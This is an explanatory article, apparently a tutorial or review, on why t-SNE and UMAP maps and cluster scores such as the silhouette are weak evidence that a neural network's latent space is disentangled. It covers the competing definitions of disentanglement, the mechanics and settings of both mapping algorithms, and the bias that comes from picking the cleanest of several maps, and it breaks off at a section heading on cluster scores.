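# Can t-SNE plots and cluster scores show that a learned latent space is disentangled?

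## What is being claimed when classes look separated in a latent space

Each layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers for each input, which is a point in a space with one axis for every unit in the layer. These spaces often have hundreds or thousands of axes. The vectors that a trained model computes for its inputs at a given layer make up its latent space, or representation, at that layer. Image classifiers and language models both have latent spaces, and a language model's vectors are usually called hidden states.

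Researchers can't view a space with a thousand axes directly, so they draw two-dimensional maps in which each input is a dot. They usually use t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) or UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), algorithms that arrange the dots so that inputs with similar vectors tend to end up close together. The colour of each dot shows its class, which is a group of inputs that share a label given by people, such as "safe" or "unsafe". A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest, whatever their labels. Classes and clusters need not coincide, and researchers colour the dots to see whether they do. Class separation is how far apart the classes lie compared with the spread inside each class.

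Papers often use these maps to compare two representations, and add a cluster score, a number computed from distances and group labels. *A Source-Free Approach for Domain Adaptation via Multiview Image Transformation* (2026), on fitting image classifiers to new datasets, is typical. The top row of its figure maps the raw features of three datasets, and the bottom row maps the features after training with the proposed method. Three scores accompany the maps. The best known, the silhouette, runs from -1 to 1 and compares each point's mean distance to its own group with its mean distance to the nearest other group. It is negative throughout the top row and positive throughout the bottom row, and the paper concludes that the new features distinguish the classes and transfer between datasets.

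Papers sometimes also describe class separation in terms of entanglement. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) plots the final-layer vectors of three GPT-2-family language models for sentiment classification, addition and question answering inputs. The groups partly overlap for the smallest model, distilgpt2, and the paper describes its representations as "somewhat entangled", while it treats the tidy groups of gpt2-medium as better organised. Such descriptions easily lead to the claim that one latent space is "better disentangled" than another, which can mean at least three things.

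### Three properties that share a name

One possible meaning is class separation itself: the classes form compact groups, far from one another.

Another claim is that a linear probe can predict the class. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a label from a representation. For two classes, it defines a flat boundary, a hyperplane, with one class on each side. Classes can be spread out and close together and still fall on opposite sides of such a boundary.

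The remaining meaning concerns factors, which are properties of the inputs that can each vary on their own, such as topic, tone or the colour of an object. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) suggests thinking of factors as things one could change without changing the others. A representation is disentangled in this sense when different, separable parts of it carry different factors. The word "disentanglement" fits this meaning most naturally because it involves several factors at once, so one cannot ask whether a representation is disentangled with only a single set of class labels.

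A small example shows how the three differ. Each picture contains one object, a square or a disc, which is red or blue and sits anywhere along a horizontal line. The shape *s* is -1 for a square and +1 for a disc, the color *c* is -1 for red and +1 for blue, and the position *p* runs from -1 at the left edge to +1 at the right. All combinations are equally common, and the class is the shape. Three imaginary models each encode a picture in three coordinates.

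| Model | Coordinates | Silhouette for shape | Linear probe for shape | Linear probe for colour | One factor per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (*s*, *c*, 10*p*) | near 0 | perfect | perfect | yes |
| B | (10*s*, *s* × *c*, *p*) | about 0.9 | perfect | fails | no |
| C | (*s* + 10*p*, *c* + 10*p*, *s* + *c* + 10*p*) | near 0 | perfect | perfect | no |

Model A is disentangled by construction, but its silhouette score is poor. Moving the object from one edge to the other shifts the latent vector by 20 units, while swapping a square for a disc shifts it by only 2, so a typical square is about as far from the other squares as from the discs.

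Model B puts squares and discs into two tight groups 20 units apart. But its second coordinate is +1 for both blue discs and red squares, and changing only the shape flips its sign. No flat boundary classifies colour correctly for more than three-quarters of the pictures, and a rule for colour derived from discs alone is wrong for every square.

Model C loses no information. A probe recovers the shape by subtracting the second coordinate from the third, and the colour by subtracting the first from the third. But moving the object changes all three coordinates, and no coordinate encodes only one factor.

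Ranking these models by silhouette score puts B first, although colour information is hardest to recover from B. The shape probe is perfect on all three models, so it cannot be used to rank them.

### Where the usages come from

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) traces the original factor-based definition of disentanglement in machine learning to Yoshua Bengio's 2009 work. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) explain the idea at length in *Representation Learning*. In their example, light sources, object shapes and materials interact in complicated ways to produce an image, and a good representation would separate these factors. They distinguish disentangling from invariance because an invariant feature is insensitive to whatever is irrelevant to the task, while disentangling aims to separate the factors while "discarding as little information about the data as is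 practical".

The same review lists general assumptions about the world that a learning algorithm might exploit, and assumptions similar to all three meanings appear as separate entries. "Natural clustering" is the assumption that classes such as object categories occupy separate regions with few points between them. "Multiple explanatory factors" is the assumption that several underlying factors generate the data. Another entry is the assumption that factors are related in simple, typically linear, ways, which people assume when they put a linear predictor on top of a learned representation. Bengio and colleagues regarded many entries on the list as aids to disentangling. So clustering might help a model find the factors, but it is not the same as having found them.

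Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) made the idea stricter in *β-VAE*. Their model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few latent variables and rebuilds the image from them, with an added weight β that pushes the variables towards statistical independence. They define a disentangled representation as one in which single latent units respond to changes in single factors and are relatively unaffected by changes in the others. Their example is a simulator that draws shape, colour and size independently, so it can produce a small green apple as easily as a small red one or a big green one. If separate latent units encode the three properties, a simple linear classifier for shape still works when colour and size change. They therefore expect disentanglement to make the factors linearly readable, but model C shows that linear readability does not imply disentanglement.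 Higgins and colleagues also warn that independent latent variables may not line up with the factors, in which case the representation does not count as disentangled.

Even within this tradition the definition is unsettled, and *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) states that the literature has no agreed one. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* points out that Bengio's original wording allows several neurons to represent one factor, whereas the common metrics assume a single neuron for each. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) collects three requirements from earlier work: a change in one factor should change only one part of the code, each factor should have only one part, and the factor should be predictable from the code. A probe tests only the last requirement. A reader who accepts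 any direction in the space as a "part", and not only an axis, might count model C as disentangled. Model B fails on that reading too, because no direction in it represents colour.

The probe-based meaning comes from neuroscience. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, asked how the brain recognises a face despite changes of pose, size and lighting. The responses one face can produce form a curved surface in the space of neural activity, called its "object manifold". On the retina, the manifolds of two faces are like two sheets of paper crumpled together. They do not touch, so the information needed to tell the faces apart is there, but no flat boundary, or hyperplane, separates them. Later stages of the visual system untangle the manifolds until a linear classifier can separate them with a hyperplane. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and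 geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They measured how many objects per neuron a layer can hold while a hyperplane can still sort them into two arbitrary groups. The theoretical maximum is two, which a network reaches when every manifold has shrunk to a single point.

That limiting case explains why class separation and linear readability so often go together, since a linear probe can easily tell classes apart once they have shrunk far enough. But the shrinking can also discard other information. DiCarlo and Cox compared two simulated populations of neurons that both untangle identity, so a probe for identity would succeed on either. In one, each manifold has collapsed to a point, and pose, position and size are lost. In the other, the manifolds are flat and aligned with one another, so a downstream readout can recover pose as well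 as identity.

Classes can also become easier to classify without wider gaps between them. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025) use "disentangled" for manifolds that a linear read-out can classify. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, they report that classification improved across regions of the human visual cortex because the centres of the classes moved apart, whereas it improved across the early and middle layers of deep networks because the points varied along more independent directions. Measuring only the distance between classes would have missed the improvement in the networks.

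Language models show a similar split. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) treats truthful and hallucinated answers as two classes. At each layer, it divides the distance between the classes' centres by the mean spread within them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people are prone to answer falsely, this ratio peaks at the same layer as probe accuracy for one Llama and one Qwen model. For several other combinations of model and dataset, it peaks in very early layers, where the classes overlap heavily and the distance between centres mostly reflects which words appear in the text.

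Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, define "entanglement" by distance, as how close points of the same class are to each other relative to points of different classes. They measure it with the soft nearest neighbour loss, which they extend from a 2007 paper by Salakhutdinov and Hinton. The loss is based on the probability that a randomly picked neighbour of each point belongs to the same class, with nearer points more likely to be picked. In their usage, a layer "disentangles" the data if it moves different classes apart, regardless of other factors. They note that t-SNE relies on similar calculations. This may be partly why the word is so readily applied to t-SNE maps.

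A class can have low entanglement in this sense even if it forms several pure groups that lie far apart, as Frosst and colleagues note. If model B stretched its second coordinate tenfold, for example, blue discs and blue squares would occupy two opposite corners, red ones would occupy the other two, and every picture would be among neighbours of its own colour. The neighbour-based measure would then show the colours as well separated, but a linear probe would fail on them because there would still be no flat boundary between red and blue.

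### From a coloured map to a claim about disentanglement

Using a coloured t-SNE plot and a cluster score to show that a latent space is disentangled assumes that the plot reflects the structure of the original space, that the score measures class separation, and that class separation implies disentanglement. Any one of these assumptions can be false even if the other two are true.

A t-SNE map is a picture of the latent space, and groups in the picture need not be groups in the space. *SAGE* (2026), which compares methods for finding the factors that distinguish one set of images from another, reflects this difference by reporting separate silhouette scores for the t-SNE map and the original vectors. Earlier proofs show that sufficiently well-separated clusters in the data produce separated clusters in the map. Readers of a map need the converse, that separated clusters in the map imply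 separated clusters in the data, but *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that this can fail. Groups that overlap in a picture may also be separate in the space, at least in ordinary projections. DiCarlo and Cox drew five flat manifolds in a seven-dimensional space from several viewpoints, and manifolds that looked inseparable from one viewpoint were clearly separate from the rest from another.

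A score computed on the original vectors doesn't depend on the t-SNE plot, but it still has to measure the separation of the classes of interest. *eMargin* (2025) tested a modified training objective on time-series data such as sleep recordings. The resulting representations got good silhouette and Davies-Bouldin cluster scores, and their t-SNE maps showed tight, well-separated spirals, but they did poorly in supervised tasks. According to the paper, the spirals inflate the scores without making the classes easier to tell apart.

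Even if the map is faithful and the classes really are far apart, this does not establish that the space is disentangled, though authors often treat separation as a stand-in for disentanglement. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) maps three latent spaces with t-SNE, coloured by whether the predicate is "are", "cause" or "require", and lists the accuracy of several classifiers as "disentanglement proxy metrics". These metrics rank the spaces differently. A nearest-neighbour classifier does slightly worse on the space of the unsupervised variant than on that of the baseline (0.837 against 0.858), while a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the classes, does clearly better (0.954 against 0.876). These accuracies do not show which part of the vector encodes the predicate, or what else that part encodes.

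*CoDeFont* (2026), a system that generates fonts, has one embedding for style and another for content, meaning which character a glyph shows. It scores both embeddings under both sets of labels. The style embedding gets a high silhouette for style and a negative one for content, and the content embedding shows the reverse pattern in its maps. This is better evidence than a single coloured map because it covers two factors and two embeddings. Still, the negative silhouette for content shows only that the style vectors do not group by character. A probe could still recover the character from them without error, as it does the shape in model A, where the silhouette is near zero.

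## How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map, and what each setting changes

Eleven points in a ten-dimensional space can all lie at the same distance from one another. A flat map cannot show this, because at most three dots on a page can be equally far apart. Every mapping method therefore preserves some distances and distorts others. In *UMAP*, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) divide the methods into two families. Some, such as principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the few directions along which they vary most, try to preserve the distances between all pairs of points. Others, including t-SNE and UMAP, favour short distances over long ones.

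In their usual form, t-SNE and UMAP don't use class labels. Researchers colour the dots after the algorithm has placed them. The separation in a map is appealing as evidence largely because the labels can't have produced it, but the algorithm and its settings could have.

### t-SNE step by step

As van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) describe it in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, t-SNE begins by turning distances in the latent space into probabilities. Around each point xᵢ it centres a Gaussian bell curve, and the height of the curve at another point xⱼ determines the probability of drawing xⱼ as a neighbour of xᵢ:

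p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points other than xᵢ. The bandwidth σᵢ is the width of the curve, so it sets how quickly the probability falls with distance.

The user doesn't choose the bandwidths. The user chooses one perplexity for the whole data set, and the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that gives each point that perplexity, defined as

Perp = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

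H is the entropy of the neighbour probabilities in bits. If a point's probability is split equally among k neighbours, its perplexity is k, so people read the setting as a number of neighbours. The denser the region around a point, the smaller its bandwidth.

As a result, t-SNE scales distances differently around each point. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows this with two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, that appear about the same size on the map. The data were already two-dimensional, so the loss of dimensions can't explain the distortion. A class that looks compact on a t-SNE map may therefore be diffuse in the latent space.

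Next, the algorithm averages the two directions of each pair, so that with n points

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

This guarantees every point a minimum share of the total similarity. If all points shared one bandwidth, an outlier would have almost no similarity to any other point, and its position on the map would barely affect the loss.

For the dots yᵢ and yⱼ in the plane, t-SNE computes similarities with a different curve:

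qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This is the Student t-distribution that gives the method its "t". It has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so it falls off much more slowly. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it to address what they call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions but the area in a plane by only 4, so a map has far too little room for all the points at moderate distances. The older method, SNE, used a Gaussian in the plane as well. There, the many weak attractions between such points pulled the dots together in the middle and closed the gaps between clusters.

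The heavy tail of the t curve keeps close pairs close but moves moderately distant pairs further apart. Before normalisation, a similarity of one half corresponds to a distance of 0.8 on the Gaussian curve and 1 on the t curve. A similarity of one hundredth corresponds to 2.1 on the Gaussian curve and 9.9 on the t curve, which is almost five times as far. So part of the white space in a t-SNE map comes from the choice of curve.

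The algorithm then moves the dots to make the q values match the p values. It minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two probability distributions:

C = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This loss penalises separating neighbours much more heavily than placing distant points together. Suppose there are only two pairs of points. If both pairs are equally close neighbours (p = 0.5 each) and the map separates one pair until its q is 0.0001, the loss is 3.9. If instead one pair are neighbours (p = 0.9999) and the other pair are far apart (p = 0.0001), but the map places both pairs equally close (q = 0.5 each), the loss is 0.69. Separating the neighbours further in the first case would raise the loss without limit, but the loss in the second case can't exceed the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, while both q values are 0.5. Placing distant points together raises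 the loss only because the q values must sum to one, so giving more similarity to distant pairs leaves less for neighbours.

In *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, a guide for biologists who map the gene activity of individual cells, Kobak and Berens (2019) rewrite the loss as two forces. One attracts every pair of points with a non-zero pᵢⱼ, and the other repels every pair, whatever its pᵢⱼ. This general repulsion pushes apart two classes that have few neighbours in common, so the width of the gap between them doesn't measure their distance in the latent space.

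To find a good arrangement, t-SNE starts with all the dots near the origin and repeatedly moves each one a small step against the gradient

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹

Each term acts like a spring that pulls two dots together if they are too far apart for their similarity and pushes them apart if they are too close. In the first steps, the algorithm multiplies all the pᵢⱼ by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. This tightens the clusters and leaves empty space between them, so whole clusters can move past one another into a better layout. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. According to Kobak and Berens, later versions use a factor of 12 for the first 250 steps.

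The loss has many local minima, so the map depends on where the dots start and how they move. Van der Maaten and Hinton acknowledge this weakness, though in their tests the quality of the maps varied little from run to run.

Their paper also contains an early sign that a map can make classes look better separated than they are in the original data. They mapped 6,000 images of handwritten digits with a variant of t-SNE that computed the similarities from all 60,000 images in the collection. A classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour mislabelled 5.75% of images when it used the original pixels and 5.13% when it used the map's two coordinates. Van der Maaten and Hinton present this as a strength, and it is one for someone exploring the digits, but anyone using the map to judge how well the original pixels separate the digits would slightly overestimate the separation.

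### What UMAP does differently

UMAP links each point to its k nearest neighbours and ignores all other pairs. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, write the similarity of point i to a linked neighbour j as

μ(i→j) = exp(−(d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − d(xᵢ, nearest)) / σᵢ)

where d is distance and "nearest" is the closest neighbour of i. UMAP picks σᵢ so that each point's similarities sum to log₂ k, and then combines the two directions into one value μᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. In the plane it uses a heavy-tailed curve much like that of t-SNE.

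In UMAP's published loss, each pair of dots attracts with weight μᵢⱼ and repels with weight 1 − μᵢⱼ. Since most pairs have no link, nearly every pair should repel at almost full strength. Computing every pair would take too long, so UMAP samples links in proportion to their similarity. For each sampled link, it pulls the two dots together and pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen dots (five by default).

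Damrich and Hamprecht worked out that, on average, this sampling minimises a different loss from the intended one. The attraction has the intended weight, but the repulsion is far weaker and shrinks as the data set grows. In gene activity data from the worm *C. elegans*, the intended repulsion weight averaged 0.9999, while the actual weight never exceeded 0.0043.

With so little repulsion, the optimal similarity on the map is close to 1 for almost any linked pair, however weak the link, and 0 for any unlinked pair. UMAP therefore mostly reproduces which points are neighbours and discards how near they are. Damrich and Hamprecht tested this by inverting the similarities in the worm data, so that a point's most distant linked neighbour counted as the most similar. The map looked much the same, and they thought it slightly better.

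They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points from a flat ring, which a two-dimensional map can reproduce exactly, and started the algorithm from the correct layout. UMAP still contracted the band of the ring almost to a line. In the worm data, a group of cells with clear two-dimensional spread under PCA similarly became a thin thread. The tight groups that make UMAP maps persuasive are partly a by-product of its weak repulsion.

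Kobak and Berens estimate that UMAP's balance of attraction and repulsion roughly matches that of t-SNE with an exaggeration of about 4 kept on for the whole optimisation. Comparing a UMAP map of one model with a t-SNE map of another would therefore favour the model mapped with UMAP, regardless of how the models differ.

### PCA and the distance function

Most users reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions with PCA before they run either algorithm. Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30 components and Kobak and Berens kept 50, mainly to save computing time. Kobak and Berens found that this step had little effect on their maps. *VirtualCytometry* (2019), a web tool for immune-cell data, keeps 10 to 50 components, on the grounds that too few bias the map and too many add noise.

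Keeping too few components is the more serious mistake, because PCA ranks directions by variance without using class labels. In model A from the previous section, the object's position spreads the vectors much more than its shape does. Reducing model A to one component would keep the position and erase the shape, so squares and discs would mix completely on the map even though a linear probe separates them without error. If classes mix after PCA and separate without it, the number of components was too small. The same number of components can retain 95% of the variance in one model and 60% in another, so a fair comparison reports the retained share for both.

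The distance function determines which points count as neighbours, so it affects every later step. Euclidean distance is the usual default. Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. openTSNE's *Preserving global structure*, part of the manual for a Python implementation of t-SNE, maps one data set in several ways. With standard settings, points of one colour land at both the top and the bottom of the map, and switching only the distance to cosine doesn't fix this. Starting from a PCA layout helps, and combining it with cosine distance helps more.

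Rescaling the coordinates also changes distances. Kobak and Berens warn that without a logarithmic transformation, a few very active genes dominate the distances between cells. In some of their data sets, giving every gene the same variance increased the separation between some clusters. A researcher who standardises one model's vectors but not the other's could create a difference between their maps through scaling alone.

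When distance matches the labels poorly, a class splits into several clusters on the map. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 400 photographs of 40 people, and some people's ten pictures split into two clusters, usually because the head faced another way or the person had put on glasses. They concluded that those ten pictures may not form a natural class under Euclidean distance between pixels. Changing t-SNE's settings would not be the right fix for this. Any cluster score printed beside the map should use the same distance as the map, or the two will reflect different geometries.

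### Perplexity

Van der Maaten and Hinton called t-SNE's results fairly robust to changes in perplexity and gave 5 to 50 as typical values. Wattenberg and colleagues found this too optimistic. They mapped two well-separated clusters at five perplexities. Both clusters were visible at every value tested from 5 to 50, but their shapes were very different. At 2, each cluster broke up into local detail.

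At a perplexity of 100, the clusters merged. The essay's account of this case was corrected in October 2016, after Van der Maaten pointed out that the perplexity has to be smaller than the number of points. By definition, the perplexity for n points can be at most n − 1. A point reaches that maximum only when all the others are equally likely to be its neighbours, and the probabilities then carry no information about distance.

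Low perplexities can produce clusters that aren't in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, and at perplexity 2 the map seemed to show dramatic clusters. At perplexity 30 the points spread evenly, as points from a single cloud should.

Higher perplexities can create false gaps between groups. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, drew 500 points from two overlapping Gaussians. At perplexity 5, t-SNE split them into many small pieces. At perplexity 50, it showed two groups but pushed the ambiguous points to the edge of one or the other, leaving a clean gap where the Gaussians overlapped. To find the cause, Liu and colleagues moved one extra point in small steps from the centre of one Gaussian to the centre of the other. About halfway, a tiny step made its position on the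 map jump from one group to the other, because the loss had two separate minima with no stable position between them.

The right value also depends on how many points each class contains. Researchers often map small test sets. In a set with ten well-separated classes of 20 points each, for example, every point has 19 other points in its class.

Perplexity 5 requires an entropy of log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits. A point can reach that with its class-mates alone, so the search finds a small bandwidth and the other classes receive almost no probability. Perplexity 50 requires about 5.6 bits, but 19 class-mates can give at most log₂ 19, about 4.2 bits, when the probability is spread evenly over them. The search must therefore widen the bandwidth until the other classes receive enough probability to raise the entropy to 5.6 bits, however far away they are. The table shows the result, assuming that probability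 is spread evenly over a point's class-mates and evenly over the points from other classes within reach.

| | Perplexity 5 | Perplexity 50, all other classes equally far | Perplexity 50, two classes fairly near, seven very far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability inside the point's own class | nearly 100% | about 80% | about 60% |
| Pull of one class-mate compared with one outsider within reach | outsiders hardly pull | about 37 times as strong | about 3 times as strong |

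In the middle case, the ten classes can still appear as ten groups. In the right-hand case, three classes that are distinct in the latent space will probably merge into one. At perplexity 5, most of each point's probability falls on a few of the 19 other points in its class, so a class may instead break into fragments. The same vectors could therefore produce one map that suggests mixed classes and another that suggests hidden subclasses. The example is plausible, since Kobak and Berens give 30 or 50 as the default perplexity in existing implementations, and both exceed 19.

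One can check for this problem without drawing anything. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) separate the neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds from the drawing, and score the graph against the class labels. Precision is the share of a point's links, weighted by strength, that lead to its own class. Recall measures how many of its class-mates it is linked to. Fast versions of t-SNE keep only each point's nearest neighbours, three times as many as the perplexity. In the example, perplexity 5 gives a precision near 1, but a point's own list of 15 neighbours misses 4 of its 19 class-mates. Perplexity 50 reaches all 19 but lowers precision to about 0.8. If both scores are high and the classes still don't appear, the drawing step is at fault. If precision is low at every setting, the classes do not form neighbourhoods in that space.

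Van der Hoorn and colleagues observe that published advice on choosing a perplexity conflicts. Kobak and Berens advise 30, but when 1% of the number of points is much larger than 30, they advise combining both values. The smaller value preserves fine detail, and the larger one keeps related groups together. The openTSNE manual describes the same trade-off and illustrates it with perplexities of 30 and 500. Liu and colleagues score how unstable each dot's position is, plot the score against perplexity, and advise a value near the bend where the curve stops falling steeply.

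Liu and colleagues also ran other tools for selecting perplexity on the same data. For one set of mouse brain cells, their own method gave a perplexity of 95, a second tool 145, a third 10, and a fourth either 10 or 145 depending on the variant. Because these results differ so much, a map at a single perplexity is weak evidence. Maps at several perplexities, such as 5, 30 and 100, take little more effort to produce. A difference between two models that appears at only one perplexity probably comes from the setting.

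A single perplexity may also be wrong for part of the data. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The map showed these distances well at perplexity 50, but when each cluster had 200 points, no perplexity they tried showed them well. Real data sets often contain classes of both sizes.

### Initialisation, learning rate, exaggeration, steps and seed

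Early versions of t-SNE started from random positions. The loss mainly keeps neighbours together and only weakly constrains where whole clusters lie relative to one another, so a random start leaves their arrangement largely to chance. Kobak and Berens built a test set of 15 groups in three well-separated families and checked whether each group's four nearest groups in the original space were still its nearest in the plot. PCA preserved all of these relations, while t-SNE from a random start preserved 23%. t-SNE did better on individual points, keeping 13% of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA kept almost none. Even on this easy test, most of the dots nearest to a given dot in either plot were not its nearest neighbours in the original space.

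Their remedy is to start from the first two principal components, shrunk to a very small scale so that the optimisation can still rearrange them. This preserved the large-scale layout much better without harming local detail. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure*, stress that this is still ordinary t-SNE with the same loss. They were responding to a claim that UMAP preserves global structure better than t-SNE, and they attributed UMAP's apparent advantage to its usual starting point, an informative layout computed from the neighbour graph. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2024) also reports that the two methods perform similarly from identical starts, and that most t-SNE implementations now begin with PCA.

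A poor initialisation typically splits one class between two distant places or puts related classes on opposite sides of the map. PCA initialisation can also fail, because a rare but very distinct group contributes little to the first two components. Kobak and Berens saw such groups end up in the middle of the map among cells they did not resemble.

The learning rate is the size of each step. The traditional default of 200 is too small for large data sets and can leave a continuous cluster in several fragments. Kobak and Berens recommend the number of points divided by 12 whenever that exceeds 200, which gives 2,000 for 24,000 points. Some programs, including the library scikit-learn, define the step differently, so the equivalent is the number of points divided by 48. In Kobak and Berens's tests, raising the rate up to about a tenth of the number of points preserved near neighbours better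 but had no effect on the large-scale layout.

Exaggeration, which strengthens the attraction between points, is harmless at the start of a run but changes the final map if it stays on. With hundreds of thousands of points, clusters on a t-SNE map swell until they touch, so Kobak and Berens keep the attraction about four times as strong as normal until the end of the run. They regard this as a real change to the loss, unlike early exaggeration, and see no need for it on smaller data sets. Late exaggeration makes clusters smaller and the white space between them wider, although the vectors are the same. If a figure is meant to show how well classes separate, the caption should at least mention late exaggeration.

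Stopping a t-SNE run too early can visibly distort the clusters. When Wattenberg and colleagues halted runs after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps, clusters looked like lines or even single dots. Such pinched shapes usually mean that the layout had not settled. They otherwise used 5,000 steps at a low learning rate, while 1,000 is a common default. No number of steps suits all data, but running longer shows whether the picture is still changing.

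The random seed determines the random start and any later random choices. It hardly matters for many simple data sets. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times at perplexity 2 on a closed loop tied in a knot. Two runs gave an unbroken circle, and three broke the loop in different places. At perplexity 50, all five runs looked the same apart from rotation and reflection. Starting t-SNE from PCA makes the layout reproducible, but does not show that the layout is right.

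### Number of neighbours and minimum distance in UMAP

UMAP has two main settings, n_neighbors and min_dist. Kobak and Berens compare the number of neighbours to perplexity, in that small values emphasise local detail and can fragment classes, while large values bring in more distant points.

The parallel is looser for small classes. With 50 neighbours and classes of 20 points, at least 30 of each point's links must lead outside its class. But UMAP only requires the similarities to sum to log₂ 50, about 5.6, and the other 19 points in the class can supply that total. If the other classes are far away, UMAP can give the outside links almost no weight, whereas t-SNE at perplexity 50 cannot. If they are only moderately far away, the outside links keep some weight, and UMAP's repulsion is weak enough that even low-weight links can pull classes together.

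The minimum distance controls how tightly the dots can pack. It changes the curve that UMAP uses in the plane but not the neighbour graph. Lowering it makes every cluster denser and the gaps look cleaner, so if clusters look compact only at a low value, that compactness comes from the drawing. A researcher can test this by redrawing the map with a larger value. Kobak and Berens also varied both settings to make UMAP more like t-SNE and found that in some cases the large-scale layout still depended strongly on the random seed.

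### Why agreement between runs is not proof

One safeguard is to draw the map several times and trust whatever recurs. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) tested how well this works by running UMAP with default settings on 31 data sets, 1,000 times on each one with fewer than 100,000 points and 10 or 100 times on the larger ones. To compare two maps, it shifted, rotated and rescaled one to fit the other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference.

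Stability varied greatly between data sets. For one artificial set of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run, even with the same settings. Aligning many maps and taking the median position of each dot recovered the true clusters. Across all the data sets, these median maps did about as well as single runs on most quality measures.

A three-dimensional Gaussian cloud has no clusters, only a density that falls smoothly from the centre. UMAP drew one with patches of higher and lower density that do not exist in the distribution. The patches were nearly the same in every run, and the median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run. An analyst who checked several seeds would have become more confident in a pattern that came from noise.

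This is possible because changing the seed varies only the algorithm's random choices. Every run uses the same sample of points, with the same accidental gaps and clumps, and builds much the same neighbour graph from them. Testing whether a pattern depends on those accidents requires changing the sample. The 2026 study added a little random noise to the data or mapped random subsets, then took the median. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns without much effect on quality, while heavier noise blurred local detail. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* gives an extreme example, in which adding one point at the centre of the data destroyed a clear two-cluster map.

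For language models, one can easily get subsets by drawing new prompts for each class or holding out half the prompts, then check whether the groups remain.

### Choosing the best-looking map

In a footnote, van der Maaten and Hinton argue that picking the best of several maps is much less of a problem than picking the model that scores best on test data, because a visualisation is meant to reveal structure in the data at hand. Their argument is reasonable for exploring a single data set, but it fails when the map is used as evidence that one model organises its latent space better than another.

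Suppose two models are equally good, so any difference between their maps is luck. An author draws 20 maps of the new model, with various perplexities and seeds, and publishes the one with the cleanest groups beside a single map of the older model. Each of the 21 maps is equally likely to be the cleanest, so the published map of the new model has cleaner groups than the map of the older one with probability 20/21, or about 95%. An author can produce the same effect unintentionally by adjusting the settings until their own model's map shows clear structure, while running the baseline once with the defaults.

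Such tuning can improve a cluster score substantially. Liu and colleagues computed the Davies-Bouldin index, a cluster score for which lower is better, on t-SNE maps of eight simulated groups. Changing only the perplexity lowered the index from 0.598 to 0.304, and across six further simulated data sets their tuning reduced it by about half. They meant this as an improvement, because the groups were real and the lower perplexity had fragmented them. But an author who tuned the map for one model and not the other could report a halved score even if the latent spaces did not differ.

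Giving both models 20 attempts removes the most obvious unfairness. Some bias remains if one model's maps vary more than the other's, because picking the best of 20 favors variability as well as quality. The rule for picking the best map also matters. Van der Hoorn and colleagues propose tuning settings by precision and recall, and note that others tune by silhouette. Both approaches use the class labels. They help someone find out why expected classes are missing, but in a comparison they select maps for the appearance being tested.

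Choosing a run by a rule that ignores the labels avoids this. *An evaluation of how connectopic mapping reveals visual field maps in V1* (2022), a brain-imaging study, ran t-SNE five times and kept the map with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence, the quantity t-SNE minimises. The rule works only among runs on the same vectors with the same perplexity and distance. Changing any of these changes the pᵢⱼ that the map is compared with, so a lower divergence for one model doesn't mean its latent space has better-separated classes.

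The simplest way to protect a comparison is to fix the settings before colouring any dots, use the same settings for both models, and publish the plots for every seed and perplexity in a grid. Readers can then see how many panels show an advantage for one model.

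## How cluster scores are computed, and the choices behind the number

A researcher can compute a cluster score directly from the vectors and their labels. People also compute scores from the two coordinates of a map, but those scores describe only the map. Using the vectors avoids the choices of perplexity and seed discussed in the previous section, but the score still depends on other choices that can't be seen in the final number.

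### Five scores on four points

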